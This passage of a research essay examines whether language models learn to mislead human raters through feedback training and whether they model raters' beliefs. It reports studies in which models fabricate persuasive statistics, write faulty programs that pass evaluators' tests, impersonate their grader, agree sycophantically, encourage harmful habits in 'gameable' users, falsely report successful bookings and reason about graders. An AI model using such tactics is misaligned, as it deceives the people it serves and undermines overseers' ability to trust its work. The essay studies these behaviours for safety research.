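The weakness may not have much to do with minds. In one of the changed versions, the persuader is a scientist trying to get an automated screening system to approve an experiment with rare metals, and the prompt avoids words like "think" and "believe". DeepSeek-R1 and the models without reasoning did no better in this version. They may be bad at gathering information before they act, whether dealing with a person or a machine.

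o3's problem seems to be more about timing. It asked 4.7 questions per hidden game, not far below the 6.1 that people asked, but it revealed 5.3 facts while people revealed 2.5. In one game, o3 opened by saying that A would increase development speed and public trust. It didn't ask about the target's values until its fourth message, when it learned that the target disliked both, so its opening had given the target two reasons to reject A. This is only one game, but it fits the averages. Moore and colleagues don't report trying the menu or the example game with o3. Both would be worth testing, as would making o3 ask about the target's values before it can disclose anything.

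It isn't clear whether newer models would do better. GPT-5 did well on Slater and colleagues' tasks, but the people in those tasks had no hidden values for it to ask about. This makes the tasks closer to the shown condition, in which o3 also did well. In Ackerman's game, even models from 2026 usually chose to pass when they should have asked a teammate for information, at least without written reasoning. This suggests that models newer than o3 still tend not to ask.

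### Persuading people instead of a bot

Moore and colleagues then replaced the bot with people. In their second experiment, human targets played someone with assigned values and earned $1 whenever they chose the best proposal for those values. In the third, targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, and a persuader could also try to change those values. The second experiment had 152 recruits and the third had 79, and the researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or to o3.

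The table gives success rates for all three experiments. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the success rates and numbers of games as if all games were independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person played several games.

| Target | Persuader | States hidden | States shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | People | 29% (23–36%), 202 games | 22% (17–28%), 199 games |
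| Bot | o3 | 6% (3–10%), 200 games | 65% (58–71%), 200 games |
| Person with assigned values | People | 34% (22–49%), 44 games | 35% (25–48%), 62 games |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% (37–65%), 43 games | 66% (49–79%), 35 games |
| Person with own values | People | 37% (26–50%), 57 games | 54% (40–67%), 48 games |
| Person with own values | o3 | 43% (26–63%), 23 games | 94% (74–99%), 18 games |

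Against human targets, o3 did far better than chance even in the hidden condition, where it had to find out their values and knowledge for itself. In both experiments, it was significantly better than human persuaders in the shown condition, but its lead in the hidden condition was not significant. The abstract's claim that models outperformed people "across all conditions" is therefore too strong.

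The samples are small because the researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's own values. This removed about half of the completed games in the second experiment and 61% in the third. The 94% comes from 18 of 83 games. If all completed games count, o3's lead in the shown condition is still significant in both experiments, and its lead in the hidden condition becomes significant in the third. But some of the targets in those extra games may have preferred the persuader's proposal from the start.

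### Why people were easier to persuade

The researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after each conversation with a human target. In the hidden condition of the second experiment, the bot would have sided with the persuader in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was a person or o3. The human targets sided with the persuader in 34% of games when it was a person and 51% when it was o3.

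The targets weren't simply making mistakes, though. Across that experiment, they chose the same proposal as the bot would have in 61% of games and an equally good one in 20%. In the other 19%, they chose one that was actually better for their assigned values. When two proposals tied, the bot kept its first choice, while a person could choose the one the persuader wanted without apparently losing anything. Targets still rarely chose the best proposal, and their bonuses averaged only 9 cents.

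People also say what they care about without being asked. This would help o3, which asked human targets only 0.4 questions per hidden game in the second experiment and 0.6 in the third. But if o3 had used this information to choose the right facts, its conversations should have persuaded the bot more often than 2% of the time. Moore and colleagues conclude that rhetoric must also have played a part.

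The printed conversations support this. In one, a target preferred a school lunch plan with more choice, and o3 replied that the extra options would cause "15–20 %" food waste. In another, it said that 2% of an ocean energy project's revenue would pay for restoring kelp beds and coral. Persuaders in the game learn only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect something, so o3 apparently went beyond selective disclosure and made these details up. Both targets came around to o3's proposal.

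Moore and colleagues also suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, but their analysis gives this little support. The number of distinct facts was not significantly related to success in either experiment, and longer messages were associated with less success in the second.

### Do persuasion and planning theory of mind come apart?

Moore and colleagues infer that models can persuade people without working out what they believe, because o3 failed when success required finding out the target's mental states but still persuaded people. This is convincing as a claim about what persuasion requires, and it resembles the point that causing a false belief doesn't require representing one. Human persuaders also asked fewer questions when the target was a person than when it was a bot, and most of their successful conversations with people wouldn't have worked on the bot.

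It is harder to conclude that o3 persuaded people without modeling them. When o3 was shown the target's values and knowledge, it persuaded the bot in 65% of games. In the same condition of the second experiment, where o3 talked to people, only 17% of its conversations would have persuaded the bot. o3 could clearly choose the right facts in this condition, so a low figure for the bot doesn't show that a persuader lacks that ability. With people, o3 may not have needed to use it, or may have done worse without the bot's precise feedback. The measure is also noisy because it relies on GPT-4o to spot disclosures, and GPT-4o missed 8 of 34 in a manual check.

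In the third experiment, o3's success rose from 43% to 94% when it could see people's survey answers, which hints that it used what it knew about them. The difference was not significant when the researchers counted all completed games, so it could be due to the small sample.

Moore and colleagues describe people's theory of mind as *causal* and o3's as *associative*, meaning that it links observable situations to strategies that tend to work. They acknowledge that limits in planning or memory could produce the same results. A persuader that has been shown the target's values, or has just asked for them, can win by matching facts to likes and dislikes. Winning therefore doesn't show which kind of theory of mind a person or model has.

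A more direct test of whether o3 uses information about a person's values and knowledge would be to show it the wrong person's and see whether it persuades fewer people. Moore and colleagues also base their conclusion about "large language models" on o3 alone, the only model they tested on human targets. Like o3, other models did badly against the bot, but these experiments didn't test whether they could persuade people anyway.

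### What a rater gives away

In the median example, showing the rater only lists of three numbers would be selective disclosure. Whether she then believes the program works depends on what she thinks such examples prove.

The model may not have to ask her about this, because her request might mention that she always checks with three numbers, or include a test she has already written. That would be closer to the shown condition, where o3 did well, than to the hidden one. But a request is rarely as complete as the list in MindGames, and whether training teaches models to exploit such hints is a separate question. Still, o3's habit of not asking offers her little protection, especially if she scores a single answer, since the model then has no chance to ask anything.

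The rater can run the program, whereas the targets in MindGames had to rely on the persuader for any fact they didn't already know. As in Ackerman's game, being open would not have served the model's goal, so o3's success doesn't show how often it would withhold facts without being asked to.

But the experiments with human targets also suggest that a model could mislead her without knowing what she thinks about testing. If it showed every rater only the examples that work, it would probably fool many of them, including her.

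## Can feedback training produce misleading answers without a model of the rater?

Feedback training can select a tactic, such as showing only the examples that work, from the answers a model already gives some of the time, so the model doesn't have to invent it.

### How the score selects a tactic

The process has four steps:

1. The model answers similar requests in different ways, because it chooses its words partly at random.
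2. Some of the wrong answers win approval because their faults are hard to see.
3. The update makes approved answers more likely, along with the features they share, such as leaving out the lines for even-length lists.
4. The next round starts from the changed model, so those features turn up more often and win approval more often.

The simplest update of this kind, the *policy gradient*, moves the model's parameters in the direction

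E[(*r*(*x*, *y*) − *b*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)]

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to request *x*, *r* is the score and *b* is the average score. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest, and E averages over the model's own answers. Training makes answers that score above average more likely and those that score below average less likely.

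No term in this expression refers to a belief. The rater's beliefs affect whether she approves an answer, but only her score enters the update. A model of the rater therefore isn't required, though training could still use one. The update changes every parameter that affects the score, so if a language model already represented raters' beliefs and used them to win approval, training would strengthen that too.

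Suppose a model that hasn't had feedback training writes programs to find the median of a list. Some are correct, some have a hidden fault that affects only even-length lists, and some are obviously faulty because they fail on almost any list. Raters approve 80% of the correct programs, 85% of those with the hidden fault, and 10% of the obviously faulty ones. The programs with the hidden fault do better than the correct ones because they are shorter, and the raters like short code. An approval scores 1 and a rejection scores 0, and the average score across all the programs is 0.465.

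In the simplest case, the model has one adjustable number for each kind of program, and the update changes it by π × (*r* − *b*). The change is 0.2 × 0.335 = +0.067 for correct programs, +0.116 for programs with a hidden fault and −0.183 for those with an obvious one. The table shows the effect of one such update and of much longer training.

| | Before training | After one update | Moderate training (β = 5) | Heavy training (β = 50) |
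|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 20% | 22% | 33% | 5% |
| Programs with a hidden fault | 30% | 35% | 64% | 95% |
| Programs with an obvious fault | 50% | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| Share of all programs that raters approve | 47% | 52% | 81% | 85% |
| Share of wrong programs that raters approve | 38% | 44% | 82% | 85% |

Raters approve each kind of program as often as they did before training, but a growing share of the wrong programs are short ones whose fault they miss. Correct programs become more common at first because they replace obviously faulty ones, then nearly disappear because the short faulty ones score slightly higher. If raters approved 90% of correct programs instead of 80%, about 89% of programs would be correct after heavy training.

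The last two columns use a formula from Itai Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, and β sets how much the score counts relative to that penalty. The best possible model then gives each answer with probability

π_β(*y*) = π_0(*y*) e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where π_0 is the starting model and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this. Shapira and colleagues prove that for any trait *g* of an answer, the average of *g* changes by Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*, with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. A trait therefore becomes more common whenever it goes together with this weighted score, whether or not it causes the high score. If the starting model always or never shows the trait, the covariance is zero and nothing changes, so training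 needs some variation to select from.

### Two small models and 45 evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main experiment on whether feedback training leads models to mislead real people, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B on a reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B on a programming task. They gave the models no instructions or training examples that called for misleading anyone.

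In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One, which they call task-specific, was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' answers.

In the programming task, a script gave each program a score of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The script's scores agreed with the evaluators' judgments (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (0.63).

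They then had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The 35 evaluators on the reading task had the passage and three minutes per question. The 10 evaluators on the programming task were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
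|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Answers that evaluators misjudged | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved the answers more often after training, but the answers were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers in a task with two options, where random guessing would misjudge about 50%. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase.

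Less careful checking doesn't explain it either. Evaluators of programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most evaluators in each setup made more mistakes on the trained model's output, but the programming result comes from only 10 people and is barely significant (p = 0.049).

### What the trained models did

The reading model had invented evidence even before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing, and in one case it persuaded an evaluator with made-up economic statistics. The model also quoted misleading fragments of the passage. It argued consistently for one answer, whereas before training it had sometimes drifted into defending the other. Its errors about cause and effect also became subtler.

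After training, the programming model's wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote (usually three to five), whereas before training they typically failed the first one. One wrong program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set for that problem. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

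Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may learn to predict the tests people write, but this may not be needed to explain the result. A program that passes two simple tests will probably pass other simple tests, whoever writes them. During training, a script with no beliefs produced the score, so the model couldn't have raised its score by working out what a particular rater thought.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators therefore relied more on running tests, which the programs tended to pass. But the script only ran the programs, so training can't have rewarded the code for confusing people. The confusing style was probably a by-product. On Artiga and Paternotte's account, it would not count as deceptive, because its misleading effect doesn't explain why the model has it.

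### A flawed score or a flawed experiment?

If the flawed score caused the misleading answers, a correct score should mostly prevent them. Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only correct choices in the reading task and programs that passed every test. They then had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong answers increased much less than with the flawed score.

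This supports the explanation more clearly for programming than for reading. In the reading task, the correct score depended only on the choice, so nothing trained the model to write better arguments, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The arguments might have misled fewer people just because they were worse.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found bigger problems with the reading task. They inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the passage, so the reward models could judge how plausible an argument sounded but not whether it was true. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which in roughly 86–88% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer, so it had little chance to learn to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code,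 the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then fixed these problems in the version with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and its grader the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell while its score rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the setup.

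According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that they limited the graders' information by design, since people with little time can't check a long passage either. That does describe some real raters. But the original paper didn't mention that the reward models never saw the passage, and it presented its training as a standard pipeline. The critics are right that this weakens the paper as evidence about how often ordinary feedback training misleads people.

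Chandna and colleagues' rerun doesn't show that the problem disappears, because no human raters judged the new answers. A model can become more accurate while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. In the median example, moderate training raises the share of correct programs from 20% to 33%, but raters' approval of wrong programs still rises from 38% to 82%. To test whether the remaining mistakes in the rerun had become more convincing, Chandna and colleagues would have needed people to judge the 28% of answers that were still wrong.

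The programming experiment is more convincing. Its main flaw, a grader that runs only two simple tests, was deliberate and disclosed. But the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Nobody has rerun the experiment without these limits.

The bugs matter less to whether misleading answers require a model of the rater. A language model can still learn to score well with a grader that rewards plausible arguments regardless of their truth, without tracking anyone's beliefs.

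### Larger models

A similar pattern appears in a much larger model, though with an AI as the grader. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on difficult math problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solution's score was the share of favorable votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but didn't use them for this training.

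Accuracy on new problems rose to about 73% and then fell while the score kept rising. Correct programs follow the same pattern in the median example under heavy training. The model had started adding comments that impersonated the judge or another participant to its solutions. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions less than a third of the way through training, and later in almost all of them. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

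This is a clear example of a fixed misleading tactic, because the model used it on nearly every problem. The judge never changed, so adapting the tactic to different raters would not have helped. A person would probably notice a solution written as if it were its own evaluator, so this exact tactic may not work on human raters.

Kenton and colleagues also told the model to give wrong final answers. At first it did, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training mostly eliminated this behavior because correct answers scored better, and accuracy peaked at roughly the same level as without the instruction. With a weakened judge, the model then learned to exploit the judge's errors. A model can therefore shift from misleading on instruction to misleading for a higher score within the same training run.

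It helped to add an opponent, run by the same model, that earned points for persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level. The opponent was meant to protect the judge, but in early trials without a word limit it learned another fixed tactic, writing at length, and won almost every time because the judge favored long critiques.

The evidence with human targets is less direct. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models argue for political positions in conversations with people in the UK. They trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the person received the one with the highest predicted effect. In Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters,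 this selection increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

The language models themselves didn't learn from this selection, and they had been instructed to persuade. But Shapira and colleagues also prove that choosing the best of several replies favors traits in much the same way as training does. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product here too. The selected replies contained more factual claims, which made them more persuasive, and a larger share of those claims were false. Telling the 405-billion-parameter model to make up information produced more false claims without making it significantly more persuasive.

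*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies a setup closer to ordinary feedback training. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48% from before training. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements). The increases were smaller on political questions, between about 4% and 10%.

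### Did the models represent their evaluators?

None of these experiments tested whether the models represented what their evaluators believed. Wen and colleagues looked for signs of deception inside their models by adapting a probe that other researchers had built to catch a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appears in the prompt. The original probe had scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, on a measure where chance is 50%, but the adapted probe did little better than chance on the models with feedback training.

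The probe may have failed because these models didn't represent their answers as wrong, which would fit a habit that training reinforced because it scored well. The models might also have represented the errors in a form the probe couldn't detect. In either case, the probe was designed to separate good behavior from bad, so we can't infer from its failure whether the models represented evaluators' beliefs.

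The models' size makes an elaborate model of the rater less likely but doesn't rule it out. Zhu and colleagues were able to read a story character's beliefs from the activations of Mistral-7B, which is about the same size. Wen and colleagues' models might have represented what a typical reader would conclude from an argument, and training could have made them rely on that representation more. The experiment shows that models can learn to mislead people without being asked to, but it doesn't show that they did so without modeling beliefs.

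The setup rules out adaptation to individual evaluators. The models received a question or a programming problem with no information about who would judge the answer, so they could not tell one evaluator from another. They may still have represented readers in general.

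## Does training teach models to fit misleading answers to the individual rater?

Unlike the models that Wen and colleagues trained, a chat assistant often has some information about the person who will rate its reply, because she may also have written the request. It can adapt most easily to an opinion she has stated.

### Agreeing with a stated opinion

Suppose a rater writes, "I think the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 3. Can you confirm that?" If the model confirms it, she will probably approve, and she will keep her false belief. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a tendency to go along with a user's views at the expense of the truth.

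Her question already contains the answer she will approve, so a model trying to please her doesn't need to infer her belief from other evidence or predict which answer will look right to her. A model that always agrees with the user can give different people different answers without representing what anyone believes, so sycophancy is fitted to the individual only in a weak sense.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found that human ratings reward this kind of agreement. The researchers estimated how well each of 23 features predicted which of two responses people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive. People also tended to prefer truthful responses, so the two incentives conflict when the user is wrong.

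*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sentences like "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. Some of this agreement could be reasonable, since another person's opinion is evidence. But the paper also cites work showing that models move further towards the user's view than that evidence justifies.

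*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models and counted only questions they clearly knew, meaning they answered correctly even after the options were swapped. When the user stated a wrong opinion, Llama-3.1-8B flipped 32.8% of these answers. But it flipped 38.6% when the user objected without naming an answer, so it may have been giving way to pressure in general. Such objections flipped 10.7% of answers for Mistral-7B and 0.8% for Gemma-2-9B, less than any way of stating an opinion did, so these two models seem to have responded more to what the user believed.

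### Agreement when it isn't warranted

Agreeing with a user's opinion is often correct, because the opinion is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore measured *inappropriate agreement*, where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They also checked in three collections of human ratings whether people prefer the more agreeable of two responses. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

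| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | crowdworkers, rating as if they had written the request | users of a public website | annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues' result came from part of the first collection. The two findings are compatible, because a feature can be among the best predictors of people's choices and still have a modest effect. Raters also strongly prefer agreement when users are right, so some of that preference is for correct answers. The large figure for Chatbot Arena in the last row suggests that some groups of raters reward models for endorsing bad claims.

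Bhattacharjee and colleagues then tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from fictional users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user each message was written for raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. The profile could have revealed what the user believed, or just made the claim seem more natural coming from that user.

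They also agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. The two groups' messages were different, which may account for part of the gap. But human raters also preferred agreeable responses more strongly when the user seemed closed to disagreement, so training on such ratings could plausibly teach models this difference.

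These comparisons used models that developers had already trained, so they can't show that training caused the behavior. To test that, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on scores from an AI judge whose instructions emphasized a value such as supportiveness or, in a matching run, its opposite. After training, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the value emphasized and 36.9% with its opposite, and it was higher with the value emphasized for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to reward agreement, so even this small gap may be larger than it would be for other values.

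### When only some users reward bad advice

Stronger evidence that training can fit answers to individuals comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In their therapy setting, training worked like this:

1. The model received a message from a fictional user with a problem such as gambling or smoking, along with notes about the user's history and character.
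2. It replied, and another copy of Llama played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as having received a thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs down.
4. An update made replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely, and the process started again.

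Some users were "gameable", meaning they gave high ratings when the model encouraged their harmful habit. The others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the problem.

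Williams and colleagues illustrated this with two descriptions of a restaurant owner struggling with a drug addiction. The descriptions differed only in two character traits, and he sent the same message both times. A model trained with 10% gameable users encouraged him to take the drug when the description called him overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance. It discouraged him and suggested exercise or meditation when the description said he was willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

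The researchers also trained models in a booking setting where the booking tool always failed. Models learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. This is the study's clearest example of creating a false belief, but the tactic was the same for every user, since none of them could see the error. In the therapy setting, models fitted their misbehavior to the person, but it was mostly encouragement. Some replies also made false claims about the risks.

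### How clear the signs have to be

When gameable users are rare, it is harder to recognize them well enough to make targeting worthwhile. If a harmful reply gains as much with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else, it is worth giving only when the user is more than 50% likely to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 2 to 98, so a sign that a user is gameable must be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. If a harmful reply gained five times as much as it lost, the sign would only have to be about 10 times as common.

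The signs in this experiment were very clear because the researchers had another model write the notes to suggest either gullibility or independence. Real raters probably give weaker signs, which should make such a small minority harder to target. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, citing the cost and possible ethical problems. They argue that their results matter if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies.

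### Beliefs or cues?

In one follow-up experiment, half of the users were gameable. The notes gave no hint of gullibility, but they said that the gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to misbehave with the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest this is because a model may at first be especially careful with someone described as gullible.

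Liking red doesn't indicate what a person believes, so this is a clear case of adapting to a cue. Training can therefore produce targeted behavior without the model representing people's beliefs. The original model may have worked the same way, treating "gullible" as just another word associated with high ratings.

In another version of the experiment, it is more plausible that the model was modeling the user. Gameable and other users started with identical notes and messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. The replies may have revealed what users thought of the model's advice, but they may also have differed in tone or wording, and the experiment can't show which of these the model responded to.

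The researchers also asked a trained model to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. In some examples, it wrote that the user depended on its guidance and took its words as absolute truth, and then planned to persuade him. The notes had already described him in almost the same words, so the model may have been repeating them rather than working out what he would believe. The model also hadn't used a scratchpad during training, and it usually justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the model finds justifications for behavior that training has already rewarded. The written plans are therefore weak evidence about why the model behaved as it did.

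To find out whether a model uses a rater's beliefs, an experimenter would have to change the belief and leave the cue alone. Suppose the notes about each rater mention a red or blue mug and a colleague's warning about even-length lists. During training, raters with blue mugs always receive the warning and reject the faulty median program. For raters with red mugs, the warning goes to someone else on the team, and they approve the program.

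The experimenter then gives the warning to raters with red mugs instead of those with blue mugs. A model that learned the cue will still write the faulty program for raters with red mugs, while a model that targets beliefs will now write it for raters with blue mugs, because they no longer know what to test.

Two additions would make the result easier to interpret. Some test raters should find out about even-length lists from something other than the warning, in case the model has only learned to react to the name on it. The experimenter should also train another copy without the mugs, because a model that prefers an easy cue may still learn to use raters' beliefs when it has no such cue.

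### Reasoning about graders

Reasoning models sometimes write about how their answers will be judged. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, call this *metagaming*, a term that covers any reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight that goes beyond the story the task presents. They studied *checkpoints* (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's o3 from a period of capability training, before any safety training.

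Metagaming became more common over this period, in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. The share of responses saying that the scenario looked like an alignment test, a narrow form of metagaming, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment tests and stayed at zero in the engineering tasks. The table shows how often metagaming appeared in three of the alignment tests, at a late checkpoint and in the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

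| Test | Late checkpoint | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| A log that the model has a reason to falsify | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| A quiz where a high score has unwelcome consequences for the model | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the drop in the second row means the model stopped thinking about oversight or just stopped writing about it. In the samples they examined from ordinary use, confirmed cases made up about 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies.

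The forum post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is skeptical that the published transcripts show any metagaming. Some are hard to interpret, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya themselves say they often couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training or in a test.

All these percentages come from tests or ordinary use, so they don't show how often models reason this way during training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found written reasoning about graders in 30–32% of o3's transcripts, but again in tests designed to bring it out. They also relay a figure from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the report Anthropic published with that model. A monitor that reads activations found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which the prompt didn't mention grading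 and the model wrote nothing about it.

In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. Pushing the activations away from the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training score, which suggests that the model was using the representation to score well.

### Scoring rules and people's beliefs

Højmark and colleagues also tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader affect its behavior. They trained two copies of an o3 checkpoint on fictional documents such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

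A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model seems to have become more sensitive to what the grader rewards as training progressed. However, these checkpoints had no safety training and may behave differently from released models.

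The grader in these documents is an automated program with a scoring rule but no beliefs, so the experiment shows that a model can act on its prediction of what a program rewards. Most of the examples from o3 also concern programs, such as hidden tests that might run after the model submits its code. Predicting what a hidden test checks can help a model score higher, but it doesn't require theory of mind.

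A few examples come closer to reasoning about a person. In one that Højmark and colleagues cite from Anthropic, Claude Mythos considered that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", a prediction about what a person would conclude. In another, o3 speculated that a language model might be scoring how believable its response was. Each example is a single transcript, and neither report gives a separate rate for reasoning about people's beliefs.

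Researchers could use the same method to study such reasoning. They would train one copy of a model on documents saying that a fictional rater thinks three numbers are enough to test a program, and another copy on documents saying that she knows about even-length lists. Both copies would then receive the same request from her, so any difference in how often they wrote the faulty program would have to come from what they had learned about her. The documents would have to describe only her beliefs, not how a model treats her, because otherwise the copies could imitate what they had read.

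### What pooling hides

In ordinary RLHF, a model usually can't tell who its raters are, and the reward model pools their judgments into one score. If the reward model predicts approval accurately, its score for answer *y* to request *x* is roughly

*s*(*x*, *y*) = Σ_t P(*t* | *x*) *q*(*y*, *t*)

where *q*(*y*, *t*) is the probability that a rater of type *t* approves the answer, and P(*t* | *x*) is the share of raters of that type among those who judge such requests. The language model can learn about differences between raters only through *x*.

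Suppose the faulty median program is approved by 90% of raters who think three numbers are enough and 30% of those who know about even-length lists, while a correct program is approved by 80% of both groups. If the groups are equally common and the request doesn't indicate which group the rater belongs to, the faulty program averages 60% approval and the correct one 80%. Training therefore favors the correct program for everyone, including the raters the faulty one could have fooled.

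The faulty program scores higher only if more than five in six raters think three numbers are enough. If that many do, training favors giving it to every rater, including those who know that three are too few, so the model learns a fixed tactic.

Pooling gives less protection when requests contain hints about who will judge them. If nine in ten of the raters who judge requests with a certain phrase think three numbers are enough, the faulty program scores 84% on those requests, higher than the correct one. The model can then learn to write the faulty program whenever the phrase appears. It can learn this without any information about why the phrase matters, because the reward model already predicts those raters' judgments.

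Such a hint is useful only if the person who judges the answer resembles the person who wrote the request, which may not be true when someone else rates the answer later. Williams and colleagues point out that this condition holds when annotators chat with the model themselves before rating it, since what they write reveals something about them. Users who rate replies in their own conversations reveal even more, especially if the assistant keeps notes about them between conversations.
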